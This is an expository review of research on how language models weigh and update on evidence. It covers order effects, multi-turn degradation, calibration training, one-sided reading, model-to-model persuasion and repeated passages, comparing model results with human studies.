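The last column of the table comes from a different test. Igoe and colleagues took a supporting result and invented a copy with the effect reversed. They showed the models each result alone and then both together, and compared the weight of the pair with the sum of the two separate weights. Qwen3 without reasoning missed the sum by an average of 7.5 decibans, a factor of nearly 6 in the odds. The smaller errors are hard to interpret because adding the weights isn't always right, since two opposite results from the same experiment suggest that somebody made a mistake.

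### Training on a proper scoring rule

A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probability they actually hold. The Brier score, where lower is better, has this property. If a claim has a 70% chance of being true, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while a forecast of 1 has an expected score of 0.3.

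Igoe and colleagues trained two versions of Ibis0 with this rule, one that answered immediately and one that reasoned first. Each version stated a probability and received a higher reward for a smaller squared error. For the classifier, they replaced the part of the model that writes text with one that outputs a single number, and trained it with another strictly proper rule.

For the version that answers immediately, training cut the average gap between its stated probabilities and the real frequencies from 0.31 to 0.03. Its updates also became about the right size, with a slope of 0.89. The classifier made the most accurate forecasts, but its slope was only 0.41 and it had the strongest bias toward early evidence. A model can therefore make good final forecasts while handling individual pieces of evidence badly, and someone who controls the order of the evidence could exploit that.

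These scores overstate how much the training improved the models' general ability to weigh evidence. When Igoe and colleagues trained a classifier on two of the three fields and tested it on the third, it kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration but essentially none of the improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones. The researchers suggest that calibration may have carried over because half the hypotheses in each field were true. If so, the calibration gain might disappear in a field where one hypothesis in ten is true.

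### Inferring a cause and predicting from it

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) built two tests that deliver evidence over the turns of a conversation. Unlike in EDB-Bio, a perfect reasoner's answers can be calculated exactly. They tested seven open-weight models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, from the 2024 Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families.

In the first test, a model receives the results of 100 tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, one at a time, and predicts the next toss each time. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads is the number of heads so far plus 1, divided by the number of tosses so far plus 2. After 8 heads in 10 tosses, it is 9/12, or 0.75. All the models' predictions tended to move in the right direction, but those of the smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, and those of the larger models often went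 too far toward 0 or 1.

In the second test, the model reads descriptions of four types of film viewer, sees 50 ratings from a new viewer, and must say which type the viewer is and how they would rate another film. Samanta and colleagues removed the titles and genres so that the model could use only the pattern of ratings. They measured how far the model's probabilities were from the ones Bayes' rule gives, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap).

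| Model | Distance for the viewer's type | Distance for the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3 billion parameters | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The largest model in each family was better than the smallest at identifying the viewer's type, but its probabilities for the next rating were further from the correct ones. One possible reason is overconfidence. A model that puts nearly all its probability on four stars will be far from a correct answer that spreads it over three, four and five stars, even if four stars is the best single guess. The comparison is also a little unfair, because the models were given only each type's average ratings, while the Bayesian calculation used the full distributions. When the researchers included the model's own best guess about the viewer's type in the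 question, some models predicted better, which suggests they had the information but weren't using it.

Two further tests used ordinary language and a simulated user. In one, a patient described symptoms over several messages, and the model judged how urgent the case was. Some patients exaggerated their symptoms and others played them down. The stronger models became good at recognizing these styles, but the average error in judging urgency stayed roughly the same as more symptoms came in. Even when patients described their symptoms accurately, the models misclassified between 54% and 95% of the cases labeled "urgent", often as emergencies.

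Taking part in the conversation could also make the answers worse. In one condition the models received the plain facts with neutral acknowledgments in between, and in the other they talked with the simulated patient. With accurate patients, five of the seven models gave the correct level of urgency a probability 0.05 to 0.17 lower after talking than after receiving the plain facts. The two largest models showed no clear difference.

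The last test used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. Models that talked with a simulated poster were less likely to blame the poster than models that only read the facts. This bias was strongest early in the conversation, and in the larger models it shrank as more of the story came out. The "right answer" here is the verdict of Reddit voters, so the test is better evidence that conversation changed the models' answers than that it made them wrong.

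*Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* tested Qwen3 models that gathered their own evidence in a game of Twenty Questions. It tracked the probability the models gave to the true answer and found that they struggled to update toward it.

Bayesian teaching is a proposed remedy for such failures. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes training a language model on the recommendations of a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. The program might, for example, recommend flights to a user whose preferences it has to infer. Its early recommendations are often wrong because it has little information about the user, but they show what a reasonable guess looks like at each point. Samanta and colleagues accept that this training improves recommendations. They note that the published evaluation mainly measures whether the trained model agrees with the program's choices,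 and their own tests suggest that a model's predictions may not match its beliefs.

### When to update, hold or ignore

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced BeliefTrack, which tests separately whether a model updates its beliefs when the evidence changes, keeps them when new evidence adds nothing, and ignores remarks that aren't evidence. The model starts with a list of possible rules or circuit faults and must state after each turn which ones are still possible. A program works out the correct answer by logic.

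Suppose a hidden rule accepts or rejects groups of three numbers, and the candidates are "the numbers ascend", "the sum is greater than 10" and "the largest and smallest differ by at most 5". The rule accepts 4, 5, 6, which fits all three candidates. It rejects 1, 2, 3, which leaves only the candidate about the sum. If it then accepts 5, 6, 7, the model should keep that answer. But if the user then corrects an earlier message and says that the rule had accepted 1, 2, 3, this eliminates the sum and brings back the other two candidates.

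Xu and colleagues ran each test three times and counted it as a failure if the model made the error at least once. By this strict standard, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed at least 97% of the time on every task. The table shows the results on the number rules for the newer Qwen3.5-9B, before and after training.

| Type of failure | Before training | Trained on number rules | Trained on circuit faults |
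|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a belief when the evidence adds nothing | 47% | 6% | 31% |
| Not updating correctly after a correction | 60% | 8% | 34% |
| Letting irrelevant remarks change a correct answer | 84% | 19% | 42% |

Before training, models failed more often when more redundant evidence had accumulated and when the correction came later. In a pilot study of 135 examples with irrelevant remarks, three larger models (Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2) also had error rates between 20% and 47%.

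The training rewarded a model for how much its list overlapped with the correct one. Across both Qwen models and both tasks, it reduced failure rates by an average of 71%. Training on either task, circuits or number rules, also improved results on the other, and the improvement carried over to irrelevant remarks, which the training had not included. Detailed instructions on how to track beliefs were much less reliable. On the number rules, they increased the rate at which Qwen3.5-9B failed after a correction, from 60% to 69%.

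BeliefTrack labels its evidence and corrections clearly, so it can score answers exactly. In an ordinary conversation, a remark such as "my doctor doubts that" may be social pressure, evidence or both. Xu and colleagues warn that a model trained to filter out too much could become less responsive to legitimate feedback.

### The same instructions at once or in pieces

A user may give a model a task in stages, for example by asking how much a baker earned, then mentioning the number of loaves, and then the price. By the end, the model has the same information as if the user had sent it all in one message. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026, first published in 2025) compared staged and single-message versions of tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving math problems. They tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and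 Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Performance was on average 39% lower when the instructions came in pieces. The researchers separately measured aptitude, which is a model's score in its best runs, and unreliability, which is the gap between its best and worst runs on the same task. Aptitude fell by about 15%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could often still do the task, but their success on a given attempt depended much more on chance.

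Laban and colleagues attribute most of the loss to models guessing at missing details and offering full solutions before the user had finished. Huang and colleagues tested this explanation on the math problems by deleting the model's earlier replies from the context. Performance partly recovered, and in the cases that improved, the earlier replies had often confused the models. These tests concern instructions more than evidence about a disputed claim, but a model that commits to a diagnosis after the first symptom could go wrong in the same way.

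Newer models still have the problem. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found a 33% loss. Python programming improved most, with some models losing only 10% to 20%. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) found a larger drop for GPT-5.2, from 92.7% to 48.5%. It attributes the drop to ambiguity about what the user wants, and proposes rewriting the conversation so far as one complete instruction before the model answers.

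Retrieving relevant documents doesn't eliminate the loss either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested ten models on five sets of questions. Without documents, their average score for matching the correct answers fell from 0.230 to 0.190 when the question came in pieces. Every retrieval method improved the answers, but none eliminated the gap.

Training can recover much of the performance that models lose when instructions come in pieces. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), that loss was at least 31%, and training guided by the models' own behavior on complete instructions recovered 75% to 100% of it. Only the smallest model became noticeably worse at handling complete instructions.

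## Experiments that reorder the same evidence

Psychologists studied how the order of evidence affects people's judgments long before language models existed, and some experiments on models copy their designs closely.

### How order affects people

Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model (1992) describes how a person revises a single belief as evidence arrives one item at a time. Its main assumption, as Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues explain in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, is that the same piece of contrary evidence lowers a strong belief more than a weak one. Supporting evidence, by contrast, raises a weak belief more than a strong one.

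In a simple version of the model, a positive item of strength 0.6 closes 60% of the gap between the current belief and 1, and a negative item of strength 0.6 removes 60% of the current belief. Suppose a person starts at 0.5 and receives one item of each kind.

| Order | Start | After one item | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, then negative | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Negative, then positive | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

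In both orders, the final belief favors the later item, because that item acts on a belief the earlier one has pushed to one side. The later item changes the log odds by 9.3 decibans, compared with only 6.0 for the earlier item. Under Bayes' rule, two independent items of equal and opposite weight would return the belief to 0.5.

In this version of the model, the difference between the two final beliefs is the product of the two strengths, here 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, whatever the starting belief. Stronger conflicting items therefore produce a larger order effect. Two positive items produce none, since each closes a fixed share of the remaining distance to certainty. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) also describes the prediction of no order effect when all the evidence points one way. In experiments on people, *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and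 inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency when the evidence conflicted, and a larger effect when the items were further apart. Training the participants in the task did not remove it.

Hogarth and Einhorn also distinguished between judging after each item and judging once at the end. For short, simple tasks they predicted recency in people who judge step by step and primacy in people who wait. For complex tasks they predicted recency either way, because people who have a lot to remember rely on what they read last. Under another theory, people who wait build a story from all the evidence, so the order of the two sides should matter little.

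Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, tested this on 159 people, who read four items of prosecution evidence and four of defense evidence in a murder case. Participants who gave a judgment after every item gave an average final probability of guilt of 0.67 if the prosecution came last and 0.48 if the defense did. Those who judged only after each set of four showed no significant order effect, which fits the story theory better than Hogarth and Einhorn's prediction for complex tasks.

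Timing should matter less for a language model, because it processes the early evidence again for every reply. But if someone has already asked for its opinion, its earlier answer is also in the context.

### Guilt ratings with the evidence reversed

Bessis and colleagues adapted their experiment from a Polish study in which 120 people, including judges, prosecutors and defense attorneys, rated the same six cases. They ran 720 trials per model with the basic instructions. Each trial was a new conversation about one randomly chosen case, with the incriminating part either first or last. In about half of the trials, the model gave a single rating after reading everything. In the others, it also rated the case after the first part, and that rating stayed in its context. The model had to reply with only a number, so it couldn't write out an argument before answering.

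The table shows the average final ratings, where higher numbers mean guiltier. The order effect is the difference between the two averages in each row.

| Rater | Ratings requested | Incriminating part first | Incriminating part last | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Final only | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Intermediate and final | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | Final only | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
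| GPT-5.2 | Intermediate and final | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| People | Final only | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Intermediate and final | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

Every row shows recency, and all three kinds of rater showed a larger order effect when they gave an intermediate rating. The smallest difference, 0.23, is uncertain because some defendants looked much guiltier than others and cases were assigned to conditions at random, so a slightly uneven mix could produce a gap of that size. GPT-5.2's order effect across both procedures was still clear after Bessis and colleagues adjusted for the case.

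Asking for a rating of the defendant's guilt halfway through the evidence affected people and GPT-4o differently. It lowered people's final ratings when the exonerating part came last and raised them when the incriminating part did, so the last part had more influence. It raised GPT-4o's final ratings in both orders, by 0.70 and 1.27 points. GPT-5.2's ratings rose noticeably only when the incriminating part came last.

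Bessis and colleagues suggest that a model may anchor on its own earlier number. Alternatively, any extra question might have the same effect. They propose using an intermediate question unrelated to guilt to distinguish between the two explanations, but they did not run that test.

They did rule out one explanation, that the differences come from randomness in how the models pick tokens. When they repeated the basic experiment with much less randomness, the average ratings for each case and condition were almost the same as before, with correlations of 0.996 for GPT-4o and 0.989 for GPT-5.2.

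They then ran another 720 trials per model with each of three alternative instructions. The first told the model to act as an impartial legal expert, the second to take its time and reason carefully, and the third to do the same and be ready to justify its rating from details of the case. For GPT-4o, the instruction to reason carefully reduced the order effect by 0.32 points, and the other two made no reliable difference. For GPT-5.2, the instruction to be ready to justify the rating increased the order effect by 0.39 points, roughly doubling it, and the other two made no reliable difference. Both models showed an order effect under every instruction. Asking for justification might have had a different effect if the models had to explain themselves in writing before giving a rating.

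Reversing the two parts also changes which one is closer to the final question, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the evidence's order from the effect of its distance to the question. Bessis and colleagues suggest adding filler text to test this.

### When the question comes

In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths tested whether it matters if a model updates its judgment as the evidence arrives or only at the end. They report that the timing of the question has opposite effects on position bias in models and in people. The guilt ratings don't show this reversal, since people and both GPT models favored the later evidence under both procedures.

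The two experiments also gave conflicting results about newer models. Cekinmez and colleagues found stronger position biases in newer models than in their predecessors, while in the other experiment GPT-5.2 had a weaker order effect than GPT-4o. The timing of the ratings alone can't explain this, because GPT-5.2's effect was smaller both with and without an intermediate rating. The choice of measure doesn't seem to explain it either, at least within the guilt ratings. GPT-4o's order effect was still about 2.4 times that of GPT-5.2 when measured relative to the variation left unexplained by the statistical analysis. This check matters because a model whose ratings vary little could have an order effect that is small in points but large relative to its usual variation.

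The task and the choice of models are more likely explanations. Bessis and colleagues compared one pair of models from one company, which is too few to establish or refute a general trend. Even the direction of the bias changes with the task. In the biology tests by Igoe and colleagues, four of seven models gave a strong result more weight when it came first. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) also found primacy when Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized news articles. If the bias can reverse between tasks, it could plausibly grow from one model generation to the next on some tasks and shrink on others.

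The order of statements may also convey information. Bessis and colleagues point out that in ordinary writing, later statements often update or conclude earlier ones. Giving later statements more weight would be reasonable for a series of news reports, but not for the two sides of a criminal case. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) gave models a text and a set of numbers that conflicted, and some prompts indicated which was more recent. The models were generally better at following the more recent source when it also came later in the prompt. Gemma models were accurate in either order, but some Qwen3 models were more sensitive to the order.

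The order of questions can change a model's answers even when the order of the evidence stays the same. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked two models and a group of people for probabilities in a task about gender stereotypes. Asking for the likelihoods of the evidence before the prior and posterior changed the models' stated probabilities but not the people's.

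*Elicitation Matters* compares asking a model to predict several points on an unknown curve in one reply with asking for each point separately. In a single reply, each prediction could build on the ones before it. These predictions were more consistent with each other than the separate ones, but less faithful to the observed data. An earlier answer can therefore act like another observation, although it contains no new information about the curve.

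### Reordering data points and doctors

Another experiment in *Elicitation Matters* revealed the same observed points one at a time in several orders, including most informative first, least informative first and random. After each point, the researchers measured the accuracy of the model's predictions and its confidence, based on the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. The models in the paper came from the Llama, GPT and Qwen families and answered without writing out any reasoning.

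The models' confidence tended to fall at first and then recover. It fell earlier when the most informative points came first. When the least informative came first, confidence stayed high for longer while the models gained little information. Adding a false point that contradicted the others reduced accuracy abruptly, and accuracy recovered least when the false point came late and few correct points followed.

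The comparison method, a Gaussian process, became steadily more certain as consistent points arrived. But a fall in confidence isn't necessarily a mistake, since a reasoner who expects a straight line has good reason to become less sure after seeing a point far from it. The Gaussian process in this experiment had fixed assumptions about the shape of the curve, and its uncertainty depended on where the observations were, not how surprising their values were. The stronger evidence against the language models is that, unlike the Gaussian process, they could reach different final predictions from the same points.

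In *Ask WhAI*, Moore, Kim and colleagues (2025) had copies of GPT-4o play the doctors of a child who suddenly developed obsessive behavior after an infection. The case resembles PANDAS, a disputed diagnosis in which a streptococcal infection triggers psychiatric symptoms. Each simulated doctor read a shared medical record, talked with a parent or other moderator and added notes to the record. Before the first visit, the neurologist was skeptical of an infectious cause, while the rheumatologist considered it plausible.

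Moore and colleagues ran a sequence of 16 visits with the neurologist, psychiatrist and rheumatologist in six orders, repeating each order three times. They tracked how strongly a simulated pediatrician believed in the infectious cause, on a scale from 0 to 10. The pediatrician's belief tended to rise over the visits, but how much it rose depended on the order of the specialists. The rheumatologist had the most influence when the child saw that doctor early, and the neurologist had the least.

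Changing the order of the doctors could also change the evidence, so this wasn't a pure test of order. The simulation produced laboratory results only after a doctor ordered the tests, so a different sequence could put different results in the record. The notes could differ too, because each specialist had read the earlier ones before writing. Some of the effect may therefore come from differences in evidence. The result is still relevant to real consultations, where an early opinion influences which tests doctors order and how they interpret them. Moore and colleagues observed that early notes continued to influence later doctors even when newer evidence contradicted the notes, and that hiding them reduced the effect.

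In this simulation too, the answer depended on how the question was asked. At the third visit, the pediatrician chose "skeptical" from the options skeptical, neutral and believing. When asked to list the ten most likely diagnoses first, the pediatrician named PANS, a broader category that includes PANDAS.

### How often a new order changes the answer

If reordering the evidence changes some answers from yes to no and as many others from no to yes, the average stays the same even though individual answers depend on order. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, instead counted the questions on which a model's answer changed. They tested 18 models that accept both text and images, using up to six orders of the same material for each question. In one example, three orders of the same passages led to three different answers about a film role, only one of them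 correct.

The table shows the percentage of questions on which the answer changed at least once. For the material that mixed text and images, another model graded each answer as correct or incorrect, and a change means that the grade changed.

| Model | Answer options | Text passages | Ranked documents | Images | Text and images mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 13% | 8% | 10% | 25% |
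| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13% | 24% | 11% | 13% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 23% | 26% | 15% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5-VL, 27 billion parameters | 27% | 34% | 29% | 26% | 38% |
| Average of all 18 models | 36% | 41% | 26% | 24% | 50% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most stable model, changing its answer on an average of 13.4% of questions across the five columns. This is a percentage of questions, not of individual answers. A question counts as changed even if five answers agree and one differs, so trying more orders can raise the figure but not lower it.

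Some of these changes also have nothing to do with order. Paruchuri and colleagues sent Gemini models the same prompt in the same order six times, on the setting that should give the least random answers. On a set of difficult medical questions with text passages, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer on 11% of the questions without reordering and on 20% with it. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 15% and 21%. On medical images, they were 3% and 10% for Pro, and 10% and 14% for Flash. Order had an effect in these tests, but the figures with reordering would considerably overstate it if reported alone. Paruchuri and colleagues ran this control only on the two Gemini models.

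More capable models changed their answers less often, with a rank correlation of about −0.95 between capability and the rate of change. Part of this correlation arises because the researchers estimated capability from the same trials, and a model that is right in every order can't change its answer. All the models were available in May 2026, so the result compares stronger models with weaker ones rather than older ones with newer ones, and it doesn't directly contradict Cekinmez and colleagues.

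The models expressed too little doubt about answers that depended on the order of the evidence. Paruchuri and colleagues gave seven models medical questions in which the evidence arrived over several turns, and compared how often each model changed its answers with how much doubt it expressed. The rate of change exceeded the stated doubt for every model, with the smallest gap for Claude Opus 4.7 (9 percentage points) and the largest for GPT-5.4 mini (62). The models' written explanations may not reveal the effect of order either. The researchers had a Gemini model classify 126 changed answers, and in the most common category (58%), the model being tested found reasons in the content for whatever answer it gave. Different judging models agreed only moderately on these classifications, so the percentage is rough.

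Changing the prompt helped in some cases, but as with the instructions for guilt ratings, a prompt that works for one model and task may fail for another. In one method, the model rewrote the evidence in a standard form before answering. On the difficult medical questions, this reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of change from 30% to 18% but raised Gemini 3 Flash's from 26% to 30%. It made no difference to either model on mathematical problems with pictures. Adding a second method, in which the model reconciled several attempts, brought Pro's rate on the medical questions back up to 29%. Letting Pro reason for longer reduced its rate on those questions from 41% to 28% but had little effect on easier ones.

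### The order of answer options

The "answer options" column, unlike the others, concerns where the possible conclusions appear, for example whether "guilty" is choice A or choice B, rather than how a model combines facts such as a witness statement and a DNA test. Paruchuri and colleagues tracked the content of the chosen option, so a model that picked the same answer under a new letter did not count as having changed its answer.

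A model that resists one kind of reordering may not resist the other. GPT-5.5 changed its choice on 9% of questions when the order of the options changed, the lowest figure in that column, but on 23% when the order of the text passages changed. The questions in the two columns also differed, so the gap isn't entirely due to the type of reordering.

The order of options often matters when models judge texts. In a benchmark posted by @LechMazur (2026), models compared two stories and picked the one they saw first 63% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 did so 66% of the time. A judge with no position bias that saw every pair in both orders would pick the first story half the time. Many models also rated the first story higher, by an average of 0.26 points on a seven-point scale.

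*Fragile Preferences* (2025) asks whether such biases merely break ties or distort real preferences. A model that always picks the first of two equally good stories does little harm, but if it picks the first even when it would otherwise prefer the second, whoever arranges the stories can change the outcome. With evidence, too, an order effect that decides only evenly balanced cases is less serious than one that reverses clear ones, although people are most likely to want help with the evenly balanced cases.

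### Averaging over orders

A user can check for an order effect by presenting the same evidence in different orders, each in a new conversation, and comparing the answers. If the user instead repeats the evidence in reverse order within the same chat, the context still contains the original order and the model's earlier answer.

Researchers can also average the answers from different orders. In the worked example of the belief-adjustment model, the average of 0.32 and 0.68 is 0.5, the same as the Bayesian answer. Two blocks of evidence have only two orders, so the average covers them all. But the number of orders grows quickly, from 6 for three items to 120 for five and 3,628,800 for ten. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) includes a proof that exactly removing order bias from models that read text strictly from left to right takes computation that grows in this way.

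Testing a small sample of orders takes fewer conversations than testing all of them. Running a list forward and backward gives every item the same average position, which cancels a bias that grows or shrinks steadily along the list. It doesn't cancel a bias toward both ends, since the items in the middle stay in the middle. Rotating a ten-item list so that each item takes every position once cancels that bias too, but requires ten conversations instead of two.

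Paruchuri and colleagues used their results for Gemini models to measure how much voting over several orders improves accuracy. A single attempt was right 62.9% of the time. A majority vote over three orders raised this to 64.8%, and a vote over six gave 64.0%, so the extra calls brought no further benefit. Asking twice and withholding an answer when the two replies disagreed also gave 64.8%, but only on the 80% of questions that still received an answer. Someone who already knew the answers could have raised accuracy to 67.4% by keeping the best of the six orders, or lowered it to 58.0% by keeping the worst.

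Averaging ratings over both orders removes only the bias that comes from order. GPT-4o's average guilt rating was 4.16 when it gave only a final rating and 5.14 when it also gave an intermediate one, so asking for the intermediate rating still had an effect. Averaging also cannot reveal evidence that a user has left out.

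## Experiments on selecting, repeating and framing evidence

Besides reordering the evidence, a person who wants a particular answer from a model can show it only one side, repeat a single argument in new words, or change how they describe the facts. Researchers have tried all of these on language models, though often with political and moral questions that have no agreed answer.

### Reading one side

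Besides running debates, Geng and colleagues had six models read one-sided texts. Each model first chose whether to support or oppose each of 51 policies, such as stricter gun control, rent control and a ban on TikTok. It then read up to 80,000 words of a single text, summarized the parts that captured the text's spirit, and chose again. Half of the 14 texts were conservative and half progressive. They included Machiavelli's *The Prince* and *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, a conservative program for the US government. In another condition, the model received only a title and did its own research on the web.

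The table shows the percentage of choices that changed and how often the models changed their actions in tasks that implied a political stance.

| Model | Choices, after reading | Choices, after research | Actions, after reading | Actions, after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18.4% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% | 25.6% | 23.6% |
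| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 15.6% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% | 9.1% | 8.1% |

GPT-5's figure of 13.5% doesn't match the paper's results for the individual texts, which average 10.4%.

Every model changed fewer choices after research than after reading. Geng and colleagues point out that research agents tend to collect short excerpts and write summaries, so less of the book's text enters the context. A web search may also find criticism of the book, which would make the material less one-sided.

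Some choices would change if the researchers simply asked twice. They could have measured how often this happens by using an unrelated text of the same length as a control, but Geng and colleagues report no such test. For Grok 4, the progressive texts offer a rough substitute. The models also rated their agreement with each policy from 0 to 100, and after the seven conservative texts Grok 4's ratings moved an average of 37 points away from its original positions. After the seven progressive texts the average shift was about zero, yet Grok 4 still switched sides on 20% of the policies. Many of those switches may have been on close questions where its choice fluctuates. The effect of the conservative texts is much too large to be explained this way. Geng and colleagues suggest that the conservative texts had more effect because the models' original answers leaned progressive, which left more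 room to move the other way.

Longer excerpts from conservative texts generally changed more choices, up to the longest tested, 80,000 tokens. With progressive texts, changes usually appeared within the first few thousand tokens or not at all.

To find out what in the texts caused the changes, Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most closely related to each policy. They tested only ten policies, on which Grok 4 changed 90% of its choices after reading the full conservative texts. It still changed 90% when the 200 most relevant sentences were missing. They conclude that the general framing of a text matters more than its specific information. However, the ten most relevant sentences on their own changed 77% of Grok 4's choices, and the 50 most relevant changed 90%, so either part of the text was enough. Perhaps almost any passage reveals which political side the text is on, and the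 model answers to match.

### Debate and persuasion between models

The debates paired models from different companies to discuss moral dilemmas and borderline requests for help. In a separate persuasion condition, one model tried to change the other's mind using an assigned technique. GPT-5 changed its stated belief in 72.7% of cases when the other model relied on facts and data, compared with 54.7% in the debates. When the other model appealed to values, social norms, empathy or respected figures, GPT-5 changed its stated belief in 60.8% to 65.7% of cases. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its stated belief less often, with rates ranging from 15.1% for appeals to respected figures to 29.3% for appeals to empathy.

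Geng and colleagues used only questions on which the two models already disagreed. This gave the models something to discuss, but it probably inflated the percentages, since models disagree most often on questions where their own answers vary. Suppose two models would each let a street artist perform without a permit 70% of the time. If one says yes and the other no, asking both again without discussion would change the yes 30% of the time and the no 70% of the time, an average of 50%. Models from different companies probably disagree more consistently than that. Still, the paper reports no control with a neutral conversation of equal length, so we can't tell how much of GPT-5's 54.7% came from the debate. The increase from 54.7% to 72.7% is better evidence that argument had an effect, because it is a difference between two kinds of discussion.

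The changes were not necessarily mistakes either, because the researchers designed the dilemmas to have no obviously correct answer. For the borderline requests, they observed that Claude 4 Sonnet often refused and tended to convince the other model that the request could be harmful, so some of GPT-5's changes may have been toward caution.

Stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation continued to ten rounds. Someone who checked only the stated answers could conclude that a model had settled when its behavior was still changing. The choice of persuasion technique did not significantly affect actions.

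The measure of action is rough, however. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which side each action favored. In one task, a model handled a border application with missing documents, and the judge counted a denial as support for stricter immigration controls. An official could deny that application under the existing rules without wanting stricter ones. The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices and its actions after reading (13.0% and 25.6%) may partly reflect this scoring.

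### Repeating one document

Many chatbots answer questions by searching for documents and placing passages from them in the context. If several of those passages repeat one source, the model has less evidence than it seems to have. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested this with GroupQA, a set of 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Each question comes with about nine web passages, some on each side.

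Naphade asked a model 200 randomly sampled questions without any documents, then added up to ten passages that opposed each answer. The passages either came from different documents or were paraphrases of a single one. The table shows how often the model changed its answer.

| Model | Different documents | Paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63.7% | 75.6% |
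| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

A paraphrase adds no new evidence, so it should not sway a model. But when models gave in to paraphrases, they did so after an average of 1.7 to 2.2 of them, so they often gave in only after a second or later copy.

It's less clear that repetition works better than independent evidence. One or two different documents moved Llama-3.1-70B more than one or two paraphrases did, and paraphrases had the larger effect only as the number of passages grew. The average question has fewer than five real passages on each side, while a model can write any number of paraphrases. Naphade doesn't report using the same number of passages in both conditions, so the paraphrases may have had more effect partly because there were more of them. They may also have been easier to follow. The automatic rating classed three quarters of the web passages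 as weak, and one of the paper's examples is a bibliography entry.

When the context already contained one passage on each side, the models needed more new passages before they changed their answers. In that setting, Llama-3.1-70B responded more to different documents than to paraphrases, although the smaller models sometimes still responded more to the paraphrases. Naphade recommends removing duplicates and deliberately retrieving dissenting views.

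The order of the passages had a small effect. With one passage on each side, models kept their original answer more often when the supporting passage came first. For Llama-3.1-70B the difference was 3.5%.

Naphade also found that step-by-step reasoning changed the models' probabilities by less than half a percentage point on average. But the prompt asked for reasoning only after the model had answered, so the experiment tested whether a model would revise its answer. It did not test the effect of reasoning before answering, as Qwen3 did in the biology tests when its bias toward early evidence shrank.

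Asking a model which document persuaded it is not a reliable way to find out. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which passage would change its answer most if removed, then removed each passage in turn to check. The model was right on 26% of questions, compared with about 11% expected from guessing among about nine passages.

### Models as senders and receivers

According to the theory of selective disclosure, a receiver should discount evidence chosen by a sender with an interest in the outcome. Several studies use language models as the sender, the receiver or both, but they provide only indirect evidence on whether models discount such evidence.

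Cheng and You had one model argue for a claim and another state its position on a seven-point scale, from strong opposition to strong support. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 raised the position of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by an average of 0.23 points, and three rounds raised it by 1.27. Over three rounds, Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised Llama's position by 1.04 points and GPT-4o raised it by 0.62. The model being persuaded mattered as much as the model arguing. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 raised Mistral-7B's position by 1.48 points, more than six times the gain with Llama.

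These gains could occur even if the receivers reasoned well. In the standard example, the prosecutor gets more convictions even though the judge follows Bayes' rule exactly. Cheng and You assume that their receivers are roughly Bayesian. They had 45 people review conversations between DeepSeek-R1 and Llama, and their assessments indicated that Llama's changes were reasonable in direction and size. The review did not test whether Llama accounted for the sender's choice of arguments.

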